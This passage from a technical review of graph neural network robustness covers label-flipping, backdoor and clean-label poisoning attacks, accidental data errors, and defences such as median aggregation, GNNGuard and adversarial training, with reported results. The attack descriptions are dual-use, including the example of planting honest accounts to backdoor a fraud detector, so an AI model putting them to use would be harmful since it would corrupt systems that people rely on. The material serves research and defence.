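Lingam and colleagues gave the attacker the true test labels in their main experiments, but the linear method performed almost the same when the attacker used a model's predictions instead. They also tested it on RTGNN, a model designed to cope with up to 40% wrong labels, and found severe damage when only 10% of labels were wrong.

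### Why swapping two classes does more harm

Restricting an attack to two classes often made it stronger. This can happen because false labels concentrated in one wrong class can outnumber the true labels. Suppose 100 training nodes from one class have almost identical data, and 55 of them have false labels. If the false labels are spread evenly over six other classes, each of those has about nine, and the true class is still the most common with 45. If all 55 are for the same wrong class, that class is the most common instead.

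In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is false and spread evenly over $s$ wrong classes, the true class remains the most common as long as

$$1 - \varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon}{s}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

The limit is 50% when the false labels all go to one wrong class and 86% when they are spread evenly over six. Lingam and colleagues prove a related result for random changes, using an approximation from earlier work: the most accurate possible classifier trained on the false labels does worst when there is only one wrong class ($s = 1$). Their experiments change at most 30% of all labels, but a group of similar nodes may include only a few labeled ones, so changing a few labels could still make a wrong class the most common in that group.

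This explanation is incomplete for attacks that choose their labels carefully. An attacker allowed to use every class could still use only two, so the extra freedom should never hurt. Lingam and colleagues found that it does hurt, because the unrestricted attack fits its stand-in model too closely. With 30% of labels changed on Cora-ML, models under the unrestricted attack were 9.9 points more accurate when trained with the usual classification loss than with the squared error the attack assumed. The same switch did not weaken the two-class attack. Against a GCN with default settings, the unrestricted attack was stronger at most budgets, but tuning the settings reversed the order. Part of the two-class advantage therefore comes from the limits of current attack methods, and a better unrestricted attack might remove that part.

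### The interclass confusion test

The interclass confusion test uses such swaps to measure how well a model copes with, or recovers from, bad labels. The tester selects equal numbers of training nodes from two classes and exchanges the labels of some or all of them. After training, the tester measures accuracy separately on the test nodes of these two classes and on all other test nodes. If equal numbers of labels move in each direction, class sizes stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the swap.

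Kolipaka and colleagues ran the test on Cora with false labels on about 15% of the training nodes. Accuracy on the two affected classes was 69.2% with correct labels and 40.0% with swapped ones (another comparison in the same paper gives 73.0% and 42.0%). Accuracy on the other classes was 58.4% with correct labels and 61.4% with swapped ones. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could underestimate how poorly the model classified nodes in the two affected classes.

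The swap works by mixing the two classes' representations, the vectors that the network computes before it assigns a label. Training normally moves the vectors of different classes apart, but it moves a mislabelled node's vector towards those of the wrong class. In a homophilous graph, most of the node's neighbours belong to its true class and have overlapping neighbourhoods, so the changed weights move their vectors towards the wrong class too.

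Kolipaka and colleagues describe the effect with the classes' average vectors, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels is swapped and each mislabelled node ends up, on average, at the centre of the wrong class, the new averages satisfy

$$\mu_1' - \mu_2' = (1 - 2\alpha)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Swapping 20% of labels would leave 60% of the original distance between the classes, and swapping half would leave none. Kolipaka and colleagues also claim to prove that message passing amplifies the effect, but their argument is weak. The amplification factor they derive is below one, and it is zero for a one-layer network, even though their earlier step already predicts that the classes move closer together in that case.

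The experimental evidence for the mixing is better. Lingam and colleagues plotted a GCN's outputs before and after their two-class attack. The classes formed separate clusters before the attack, but many clusters overlapped afterwards, and the two attacked classes overlapped most.

### Backdoors

A backdoor combines poisoning with evasion. Before training, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training nodes that have a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker can later add the trigger to another node to make the model predict that label, while predictions for nodes without the trigger stay mostly normal.

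On a graph, the trigger can be a set of feature values or a small group of extra nodes linked in a particular pattern. The trigger doesn't have to be in the target's own record, because message passing can bring it in from a neighbour.

Kolipaka and colleagues tested a simple feature trigger. They picked random nodes from one class, set certain features to 1 in all of them, and gave them all the same false label. The table shows accuracy in percent on Photos (Amazon products), Cora and CS (computer scientists who have written papers together). The last column is for a model retrained without the known poisoned nodes.

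| Dataset | Unaffected nodes, poisoned model | Affected nodes, poisoned model | Affected nodes, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 95.0 | 33.9 | 92.0 |
| Cora | 67.4 | 25.6 | 46.9 |
| CS | 89.3 | 0.0 | 92.8 |

On Photos, the poisoned model was as accurate on unaffected nodes as the retrained one (95.0% against 94.1%), so testing only those nodes would not have revealed the attack. Kolipaka and colleagues considered stealth when choosing the number of poisoned nodes, but they did not test whether a detector could find them. They also report accuracy rather than the share of nodes that received the attacker's chosen label, so their results measure how much damage the trigger did but not how precisely the attacker could control it.

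An operator might find these poisoned nodes by checking for wrong labels. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies clean-label backdoors, where every poisoned node keeps its correct label. In a payment network, for example, an attacker could open honest accounts that all make the same unusual series of payments, wait for investigators to label them "legitimate", and later make the same payments from fraudulent accounts.

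The attack in that paper uses a trained selector to choose which nodes to poison, so it depends on the quality of the other labels. The attack's success rate stayed higher when labels were missing at random than when labels were wrong or the target class was missing some labels.

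## Mistakes that nobody intended

An attacker chooses false values whose effects add up, whereas accidental errors often point in different directions, so averaging over neighbours partly cancels them. But averaging also passes errors to other nodes. Whether a GNN corrects bad data or makes it worse depends largely on whether neighbouring nodes share the same error.

### Independent and shared errors

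Suppose a node takes the mean of 16 records, and each record contains an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25. If all 16 records contain the same error, the mean contains it in full, and the standard deviation stays at 1. More generally, if every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the mean of $n$ records has an error of

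$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of only 0.2, 16 records leave an error of 0.5, and no number of records can bring it below 0.45.

The same averaging that reduces an error at one node spreads it to others. If every node averages over 16 records, a single error of 1 shrinks to 1/16 at the node where it occurred and appears as 1/16 at 15 other nodes. Independent errors of size 1 in all 16 records typically move the mean by 1/4, because they partly cancel. An attacker who shifts all 16 records by 1 in the same direction moves the mean by 1, and an accident that shifts them the same way does equal harm.

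Unequal weights reduce the benefit of averaging. If an attention layer gives one record a weight of 0.7 and the other fifteen 0.02 each, independent errors shrink only to 0.70 of their original size. A second layer may also add little, because it mostly averages the same records again. In the five-node example, independent errors of 1 at every node leave an error of 0.50 at B after one layer and 0.49 after two.

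### When averaging separates the classes

Averaging can also blur the differences between classes. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2021) compares this loss with the gain from reducing noise. It uses the contextual stochastic block model, the two-class random graph in which Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness. Two nodes are connected with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. Each node has $d$ features, which vary around the class average, $\mu$ or $\nu$, each with variance $1/d$.

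The data are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put every labelled node of one class on one side and every labelled node of the other class on the other. Without the graph, this almost certainly fails when the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. After one round of averaging, the limit falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{dD}$, where $D$ is the expected number of neighbours. With 100 neighbours, the classes could be about ten times closer together. The result has three conditions:

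- The number of nodes, $n$, grows faster than $d \log d$ but no faster than some power of $d$.
- Both $p$ and $q$ are much larger than $\log^2(n)/n$, so a typical node has far more than $\log^2 n$ neighbours.
- The ratio $(p-q)/(p+q)$ stays above some fixed positive number.

Cora falls far short of the second condition, since $\log^2 n$ is about 62 at its size and its nodes have about four neighbours on average. The guarantee also requires a distance larger than the limit by a factor that grows with $\log n$. The theorem therefore explains why averaging helps but can't predict how much it helps on a graph like Cora.

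The third condition matters because, as Baranwal and colleagues show, averaging moves the class means to approximately

$$\frac{p\mu + q\nu}{p+q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{q\mu + p\nu}{p+q}$$

The distance between them is multiplied by $(p-q)/(p+q)$, while the noise is divided by $\sqrt{D}$. The table shows the results for 16 neighbours, with distance and noise both starting at 1. It ignores chance differences between neighbourhoods.

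| Neighbours from the same class | Distance after averaging | Noise after averaging | Distance / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.5, sides swapped | 0.25 | 2.0, sides swapped |

When 60% of a node's neighbours share its class, averaging already does more harm than good. At 50%, the two class means coincide and the averages contain no information about the class. At 25%, the classes are separable again, but their means have swapped sides.

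A model trained on a graph like the one in the last row can learn the swap. But if most nodes in the training graph have neighbours of their own class, the model will misclassify the exceptions, such as a fraudster who trades mainly with honest shops. Baranwal and colleagues also prove that a trained classifier keeps working on a new graph with different values of $p$ and $q$, but only if $p$ is again clearly larger than $q$. Bahi surveys twelve application domains and finds that heterophily weakens the same models in almost all of them.

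### Noisy features in trained networks

In *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* (2021), Liu, Ding and colleagues replaced the features of a random 10% of nodes in Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed with random numbers. Up to a point, adding layers to a GCN made it considerably more accurate on the damaged nodes, because their neighbours' data increasingly replaced their own. But accuracy on the intact nodes fell beyond two layers.

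Residual connections reversed the trade-off. The researchers tested them in APPNP, a network that processes each node separately and then averages the results repeatedly:

$$h^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\, S\, h^{(k)} + \alpha\, h^{(0)}$$

With connections that add back a share $\alpha$ of each node's original vector at every step, extra steps kept improving accuracy on intact nodes but barely helped damaged ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, at least a tenth of a node's original error survives any number of steps. The connections protect a node from its neighbours' errors but also preserve its own, so the researchers went on to design a network that sets $\alpha$ separately for each node.

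### Wrong labels in the standard benchmarks

Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, searched for labelling errors that were already in popular benchmark graphs. Nobody has a complete list of these errors, so they train a detector on artificial ones:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the existing labels.
2. Among the validation nodes, count how often the GNN confidently predicts class $j$ for a node labelled $i$. The counts give an estimate of how often each class receives each wrong label.
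3. Change the labels of half the validation nodes according to these estimates.
4. Train a small neural network to recognise the changed nodes. Its inputs measure how well a node's label agrees with the GNN's predictions for that node and its neighbours, and with the neighbours' labels.
5. Use this network to score the remaining nodes.

The method relies on homophily, so a correct label on an unusual node can look like an error. Li and colleagues tested it by planting random label errors and measuring the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged nodes are mislabeled and the detector flags most mislabeled nodes. With 10% of labels wrong, the score was 0.79 on Cora and 0.56 on CiteSeer. With 2.5% wrong, which is probably closer to real data, it fell to 0.45 and 0.24.

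They then ran the detector on the original labels of Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv and read the 30 most suspicious papers in each. On average, they judged 39% of these papers' labels to be likely or clear errors. This shows that the detector saves a human checker time, but 39% is not an estimate of the error rate across a whole dataset.

For PubMed, Li and colleagues could calculate a minimum error rate without the detector. The dataset's three classes correspond to three diabetes keywords in the PubMed database. When they looked up all 19,717 papers, they found 1,256 with two of the keywords, 39 with all three and 71 with none. If a paper had more than one, the dataset's creators had kept the first in alphabetical order. At least 6.91% of the labels are therefore wrong or ambiguous. Li and colleagues cite an audit of ten text, image and audio benchmarks that found an average error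 rate of 3.4%.

Removing the doubtful papers from the test set raised a GCN's measured accuracy from 86.71% to 89.11%, although the model itself was no better. If doubtful papers were as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, the GCN had agreed with the given label on only about 54% of them. Differences of a point or two between methods on PubMed may therefore partly reflect how well each method reproduces the alphabetical rule.

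Other detectors also miss many errors. *Draw a Portrait of Your Graph Data* (2025) tested one on a graph of facts with deliberately flipped labels. Of the nodes the detector classed as hard to learn, 97.3% had flipped labels, but these made up only 48.9% of all flipped nodes.

### Whether wrong labels harm nearby nodes most

*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared a GCN with 17 methods for coping with wrong labels, on eight datasets. The training and validation labels were corrupted, while the test labels were kept clean. With uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. With pair noise, all wrong labels within a given true class are the same, as if an annotator consistently confused two subjects. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on Cora in percent, averaged over ten runs.

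| Wrong labels | Uniform noise | Pair noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 10% | 78.6 | 76.4 |
| 30% | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 44.2 |

Pair noise does more harm at every rate. Lingam and colleagues found on ogbn-arxiv that deliberately chosen errors can do far more harm than the same number of random ones.

Averaging over many neighbours helps against uniform noise but much less against pair noise. Wang and colleagues trained a GCN with half of all labels wrong and measured how often it reproduced the wrong labels of its training nodes. On Amazon Computers, where a node has about 36 neighbours, it reproduced 22% of them under uniform noise and 70% under pair noise. On CiteSeer, with fewer than three neighbours per node, it reproduced over 96% of them in both cases.

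To test whether the harm is local, they grouped the unlabelled nodes by what their direct neighbours' training labels were like. The figures are a GCN's accuracy in percent with 30% uniform noise.

| Unlabelled nodes with | Cora (3.9 neighbours on average) | Amazon Photos (31.1 neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly labelled neighbour | 80.8 | 92.2 |
| No labelled neighbour | 72.0 | 89.8 |
| A wrongly labelled neighbour | 51.6 | 87.0 |

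On Cora, wrong labels clearly harm direct neighbours more than other nodes. The wrong labels were chosen at random, so they probably caused the 29-point gap between the first and last rows. Nodes without a labelled neighbour may differ in other ways, such as having fewer links. Wang and colleagues did not divide these nodes by distance, so the results do not show how quickly the harm fades beyond one step.

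A mislabelled node harms predictions for nearby nodes because training associates the data of its whole neighbourhood with the wrong class. On Amazon Photos, most nodes have other labelled nodes nearby, which offset the error.

General-purpose methods for noisy labels rarely helped. Methods designed for graphs did better on some datasets, but no single method did better on all of them. NRGNN, one of several methods that alter the graph's links, raised accuracy on nodes next to wrongly labeled ones from 51.6% to 78.8% on Cora, but it lowered accuracy in all three groups on Amazon Photos.

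In all these tests, a label's chance of being wrong did not depend on the node's features or links, but real annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous cases. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) provides ten datasets with six types of noise that depend on a node's features or links, which should make future comparisons more realistic.

### Missing and outdated features

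Citation benchmarks also overstate how well GNNs cope with missing data. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) removed all the features of randomly chosen nodes. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, every model they tested stayed accurate until 85–90% of nodes had lost their features. On graphs of air-quality sensors and electrical sensors, accuracy dropped much earlier, often when only a few nodes had lost theirs.

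Ferrini and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity. About 99% of the entries in Cora's feature table are zeros, so each entry contains little information. In support, they prove an upper bound on how much information about the labels is lost when entries are missing, but the bound is too loose to confirm their explanation. With half of Cora's entries missing, it allows a loss of about 70 bits per node, while a choice among seven classes contains at most 2.8 bits. The experiments are better evidence, though information from neighbouring nodes may explain part of the result by making up for the missing data.

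Whether a value is missing can also depend on the value itself. For example, a patient may be less likely to report a high weight. If an operator fills such gaps with the average of the reported weights, the filled-in values tend to be too low, and averaging over similar patients won't correct the error.

A change in which values are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data with half of the values missing, mostly high ones. In most cases, the models did worse when tested with a quarter of the values missing at random than with half missing in the same way as in training.

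One remedy is to give the network an extra input for each feature, indicating whether that feature's value is missing. Ferrini and colleagues tried this on relational databases with natural gaps. In a database of clinical trials, where 23.9% of values were missing, the extra inputs reduced the average error in predicting a site's success rate from 0.424 to 0.375. They did not help in a database with almost no gaps.

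This remedy requires knowing which values are missing. An outdated value looks like any other, so an operator would need to store the date of each update to give the network similar information. Outdated values are also likely to be wrong in the same way. For example, if a nightly import of payments stops, every active account's total will be too low.

### False links from record matching

Many graphs come from databases in which several records describe the same person. Software compares names, birth dates and other details and links records that look alike. In the standard method, if record A matches B and B matches C, the software treats all three as the same person. A single false match between two people's records therefore merges the two people into one.

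Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that this risk grows with population size. They worked with South Africa's national HIV laboratory data, which contain over two billion test records. About 85% of the records have no unique identifier, and spelling errors and missing details are common. They compared the standard method with ten others on one sample of these data and three simulated datasets. Methods that look for densely linked groups, and so can ignore a single stray link, reduced matching errors by up to 66%.

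Lauren and colleagues did not train a GNN, but how matching errors would affect one follows from message passing. Suppose a false match merges two accounts with 20 trading partners each. The merged node has 40 partners, and each partner of the first account is now two steps from all 20 partners of the second. In a two-layer network, that creates up to 400 new pairs of accounts that can affect each other's predictions. A missed match instead splits one account's history between two nodes, each with fewer neighbours.

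Other mistakes change features and links together. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) notes that when a node is missing, its edges are missing too. It also distinguishes exact duplicates from near duplicates, whose details contradict each other. Even an exact duplicate matters in a GNN with mean aggregation, because the average for a neighbour linked to both copies includes the same record twice.

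### Which real errors are shared

*NGDBench* (2026) lists data entry, text recognition, faulty sensors, transmission and inconsistent conversion among the common sources of wrong values. Typing errors by different people are probably close to independent. But a faulty sensor model, a wrong unit conversion or an annotator who always confuses the same two classes affects many records in the same way. PubMed's alphabetical rule has the same effect, because papers with several keywords always lose the later ones. False matches may also cluster, since Lauren and colleagues observe that common first names produce many candidate matches with little evidence.

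Tests that add random errors to a graph can misjudge the effect of real ones. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) compared simulated errors with the real errors made by software that builds graphs from text. It found that common error models were a poor substitute for the real errors when measuring properties such as how central a node is.

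The effect of a shared error also depends on where the faulty nodes are. Suppose a quarter of a city's sensors are the same model, which reads 1 unit too high. If they are scattered evenly, a mean over 16 sensors is about 0.25 too high everywhere. If they are all in one district, means inside that district are 1 unit too high, while most others are correct. A network can learn to subtract the constant 0.25 in the scattered case, but only if the fault is present during training.

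## Limiting how much one neighbour counts

With mean aggregation, one false record can move a neighbour's output as far as the attacker likes if its value is large enough. Some defences replace the mean or cut suspicious links. Others let a node rely on its own record, restrict the trained weights, or train the model on attacked graphs.

### Medians and other robust averages

In the five-node example, when A's score is raised to 8, B combines the values 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2, so the system flags B, but their median is 0. If A's score were 8,000, the mean would be 2,000 and the median would still be 0.

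The breakdown point measures this difference. It is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, write it for an aggregate $t$ of $n$ vectors $X$ as

$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n} \left\{ \frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X_m} \left\| t(X) - t(\tilde X_m) \right\| = \infty \right\}$$

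where $\tilde X_m$ is a copy of $X$ with up to $m$ of the vectors replaced. A single replacement can move a mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$. The best possible value is about one half, because once bad values are in the majority, nothing in the data shows which group is honest.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, replaced the GCN's weighted average with a median or a trimmed mean, each computed separately for every feature. The trimmed mean discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest.

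A median is awkward to train through, because it passes a gradient only to the middle value. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, therefore proposed the Soft Median, a weighted mean that gives less weight to vectors far from the median:

$$\mu(X) = \sum_v s_v x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_v - \bar x\| / (T\sqrt d)\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-\|x_u - \bar x\| / (T\sqrt d)\right)}$$

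Here $\bar x$ is the vector of feature medians, $d$ is the number of features, and the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The result is the ordinary mean when $T$ is very high and the single vector closest to $\bar x$ when $T$ is near zero.

The table applies the four aggregators to B when A's score is 8, and to E when D's score is 8 instead.

| Aggregator | Breakdown point | B, from 8, 0, 0, 0 | E, from 8, 0 |
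|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | 2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean ($\alpha = 0.25$) | $(\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor + 1)/n$ | 0 | 4 |
| Median | about 1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| Soft Median ($T = 1$) | about 1/2 | 0.001 | 4 |

None of them protects E. E has only D's value and its own to combine, so one bad value is half its input, and the median of two numbers is their mean. Nodes like E are common in sparse graphs such as Cora.

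To protect such nodes, both of Geisler's papers combine robust averages with graph diffusion, which adds weighted links between nodes several steps apart. If E also had links to B and C with equal weights, it would receive 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the median would be 0. The added links extend the model's reach, so the $k$-step limit no longer holds on the original graph.

### False values within the normal range

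A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that a minority of bad values cannot push the aggregate to infinity. The Soft Median has this breakdown point at every finite temperature, but with $T = 10$, B's output in the example would be 1.04, and the system would still flag it.

Attackers also don't need extreme values. Suppose a node combines nine scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.6, so that both the mean and the median are 0.8, just below the threshold of 0.9. An attacker who controls the two lowest scores, 22% of the total, raises both to 1.6, which is within the normal range. The median rises to 1.2, further than the mean, which rises to 1.13.

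The median moves less when the correct values are close together, because each false value that crosses from below the median to above it shifts the median only to the next value up. Coordinated changes can also build up over layers. If the first layer shifts most of a node's neighbours in the same direction, the median the second layer computes for that node shifts that way too.

In one test, Geisler and colleagues attacked the edges of a network and measured how far a layer's outputs moved. The outputs moved only about 20% less with the Soft Median than with the GCN's weighted sum. They warn that the best possible breakdown point does not prove robustness against an attacker and can give a false sense of security.

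### What robust averages gain and cost

Chen and colleagues tested their aggregators with Nettack, allowing one to five edge changes per target. They combined the five accuracies into one score that gives more weight to larger attacks. Under direct attacks on Cora, a GCN scored 14% of the maximum and the median network scored 31%. On PubMed, they scored 8% and 25%. The median network did much better in relative terms, but it still failed on most of the heavily attacked targets.

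The median was 0.1 to 1.2 points more accurate than the GCN on clean data from all four datasets. The trimmed mean gave similar results, partly because the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.45. With that setting, their formula gives the same result as the median for any set of up to ten values.

The Soft Median slightly lowers accuracy on clean graphs but raises it under attack. On Cora-ML, a GCN on a diffused graph was 84.2% accurate with ordinary aggregation and 82.4% with the Soft Median. After an attack that changed 10% of the edges, accuracy was 67.4% with ordinary aggregation and 75.2% with the Soft Median. An earlier version, the Soft Medoid, has a steeper trade-off. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.2 made the network more robust but reduced clean accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.3% to 77.0%.

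Robust averages can also discard real evidence. If four of an account's ten trading partners have a suspicion score of 1 and the other six have a score of 0, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0, the same as for an account with no suspicious partners. This is a particular problem on graphs with low homophily, where the few neighbours that share a node's class can look like outliers.

These defences target false links and do not necessarily protect against false features. Geisler and colleagues found that the Soft Medoid made a network more robust to changed edges but less robust than a GCN to changed features. They also give settings that improve its robustness to changed features.

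### Cutting links between dissimilar nodes

The Jaccard filter removes an edge if the similarity of its two nodes is below a threshold, as did the pruning that weakened simple injection attacks. For papers described by their words, the similarity is the number of words that appear in both papers divided by the number that appear in either. Two papers that each contain 20 distinct words and share four of them have a similarity of 4/36, or about 0.11.

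The filter's effect on accuracy depends on the threshold and the data. When Chen and colleagues removed only edges between papers with no words in common, accuracy fell by less than a point on Cora and Cora-ML and rose slightly on CiteSeer and PubMed. With a threshold of 0.01, Geisler and colleagues measured a loss of almost five points on Cora-ML (82.3% to 77.5%), although their later paper reports a loss of less than one point.

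GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed against poisoning, makes a similar comparison in every layer. It computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between the current vectors of node $u$ and each neighbour $v$, and turns it into a weight:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u + 1}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is not zero. Suppose the example accounts had several features, and B's similarity was 0.1 to A, 0.8 to C and 0.9 to D. A's weight at B would fall from 0.25 to 0.04, and its score of 8 would add 0.33 to B's output instead of 2.

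GNNGuard then uses a small trained function of $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ to decide whether to remove the edge. It also blends each layer's weights with those of the previous layer, because removing many edges at once can make training unstable.

Nodes with a single neighbour are vulnerable here too. E's only neighbour is D, so D's weight is 1/2 for any similarity above zero, unless the removal step cuts the edge. Attackers can also make false nodes resemble their targets, as in the camouflaged injection attacks.

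Zhang and Zitnik report that GNNGuard outperformed earlier defences by 15.3% on average without reducing accuracy. But a filter that compares node features works badly under heterophily, where many true links join dissimilar nodes. Such a filter could cut the links between a fraudster and the honest shops they trade with, which may be the evidence an investigator needs. For these graphs, Zhang and Zitnik compare the nodes' structural roles (the patterns of links around them) instead.

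### Choosing between a node's own record and its neighbours'

AirGNN, which Liu, Ding and colleagues designed after their tests of residual connections, sets the balance between the two separately for each node. If $x_v$ is the node's own vector and $a_v$ the average over its neighbourhood, each step computes

$$h_v = (1-\beta_v)\,x_v + \beta_v\,a_v, \qquad \beta_v = \max\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|a_v - x_v\|},\; 0\right)$$

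If a node's own record is less than $\tau$ away from the neighbourhood average, the node keeps its record. Otherwise it takes the average, moved towards its own record by a distance of $\tau$.

With $\tau = 1$ and A's score at 8, A's neighbourhood mean is 4, so its output after one step is 5. B's mean is 2, so its output is 1, which is half the plain average but still above the threshold. If A's score were 80, B's mean would be 20 and its output 19. The rule helps nodes whose own features are wrong, but offers little protection against a neighbour with a very large false value.

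The same rule can cause errors on graphs with low homophily. A fraudster who trades with honest shops really does differ from neighbouring nodes, but the rule treats the difference as a sign that the fraudster's own record is unreliable. But if $\tau$ is too high, clean nodes lose much of the benefit of averaging.

Chen and colleagues' comparison included SimPGCN, another network that balances links against feature similarity. On PubMed, it was the most accurate model on clean data and the most robust against indirect attacks, where it reached 83% of the highest possible score, compared with 61% for a GCN. It reached only 16% against direct attacks.

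### Restricting the weights

A false value can also grow as it passes through the trained weights. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, measure a model's vulnerability as the probability that altering its input within a distance $\varepsilon$ changes its output by more than $\sigma$. For feature attacks on a GCN with $L$ layers, they prove that

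$$\text{Adv}_\varepsilon[f] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_\infty \;\cdot\; \max_u \hat w_u$$

Here $\|W_l\|_\infty$ measures the size of the weights in layer $l$, and $\hat w_u$ is the sum of the normalised walks of $L-1$ steps that start at node $u$. One factor describes the model and another describes the graph, as in Di Giovanni and colleagues' sensitivity bound. Dense graphs tend to have larger walk totals and therefore weaker bounds.

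A defender can't easily change the graph but can control the model's weights. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore propose GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training so that they hardly stretch the vectors they multiply. The researchers report that GCORN outperformed existing defences against feature attacks while maintaining accuracy. It doesn't compare neighbours, so it has no built-in bias towards homophilous graphs, but it also can't detect a false neighbour.

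The bound may be too loose to be useful for a real network. It limits a probability, so a value above 1 rules nothing out. The bound depends on a measure of matrix size that can be anywhere from 1 to 8 for an orthonormal matrix with 64 rows and columns, even though such a matrix preserves ordinary length. Two such layers could multiply the bound by up to 64. The corresponding bound for GIN is positive even when $\varepsilon = 0$, where the true vulnerability is zero.

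Abbahaddou's thesis also describes RobustCRF, which adjusts an already trained model's predictions on the assumption that similar inputs should receive similar predictions. The operator doesn't have to change the architecture or retrain the model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the architecture and looks for weights that do well even on the worst graph within the attacker's budget, $\Phi(G)$:

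$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} L\left(f_\theta(\hat G)\right)$$

The repeated attacks make training slower, and too loose a budget can teach the model to ignore the links, as happened with GPRGNN.

In 2020, Geisler and colleagues considered adversarial training promising against changed features but apparently ineffective against changed links. Gosch and colleagues later found, in inductive tests, that it improved robustness to changed links.

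### Attacks that know the defence

Most tests of defences use attacks designed to fool an ordinary GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) instead used adaptive attacks that exploit full knowledge of the model, its data and its defence. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to test, including the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard and the Soft Median. They left out adversarial training. To be fair to the defences, they tuned each one's settings for robustness while keeping clean accuracy constant.

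Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. For attacks on the whole test set, this measure is based on how much more accurate a model remains than a classifier that ignores the links. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. Robust aggregation and GRAND, which trains on randomly blanked features, still helped in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

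An attacker can get past a filter simply by considering only edges that the filter would keep. A first working attack on the Jaccard filter took about half an hour to develop. An attack on SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified version of its link matrix, took three days to develop and reduced the model's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges.

Attacks that deleted edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard and the Soft Median. This makes sense because both defences give suspicious neighbours less weight but cannot restore an honest neighbour whose link is missing.

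When Mujkanovic and colleagues compared different defences, the more accurate models also tended to be more robust. Within a single model, however, adjusting the Soft Medoid's temperature still trades accuracy against robustness.

These results describe a worst case, because few attackers know everything about a model. They also concern changed links, and only one of the seven defences had considered changed features, so there is much less evidence about false records in existing accounts.

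### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, studied a less informed attacker in more than 453,000 experiments. This attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it has to plan the attack using a substitute model. They compared six published attacks with a simple baseline that uses the nodes' degrees and features to choose which edges to change, without gradients or a substitute model.

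The researchers tuned each model on clean data and attacked 50 nodes that it had classified correctly, including ten with the most neighbours and ten with the fewest. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one edge change at prediction time.

| Model and attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, simple baseline | 13.20 | 15.20 | 10.93 |
| GCN, strongest published attack | 32.13 | 34.53 | 35.87 |
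| GNNGuard, simple baseline | 6.27 | 4.67 | 6.53 |
| GNNGuard, strongest published attack | 8.40 | 4.67 | 4.27 |

PR-BCD, the most successful attack against the GCN on Cora, succeeded on only 8.13% of targets with GNNGuard, and two other attacks reached 8.40%. The standard deviations for GNNGuard on Cora were roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, so the ranking of attacks there means little. On PubMed, the baseline was more effective against GNNGuard than any published attack.

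GNNGuard was the best defence in these tests. On average across these three graphs, attacks made defended models misclassify about 20% of targets with one change and 41% with five, compared with 28% and 52% for undefended models.

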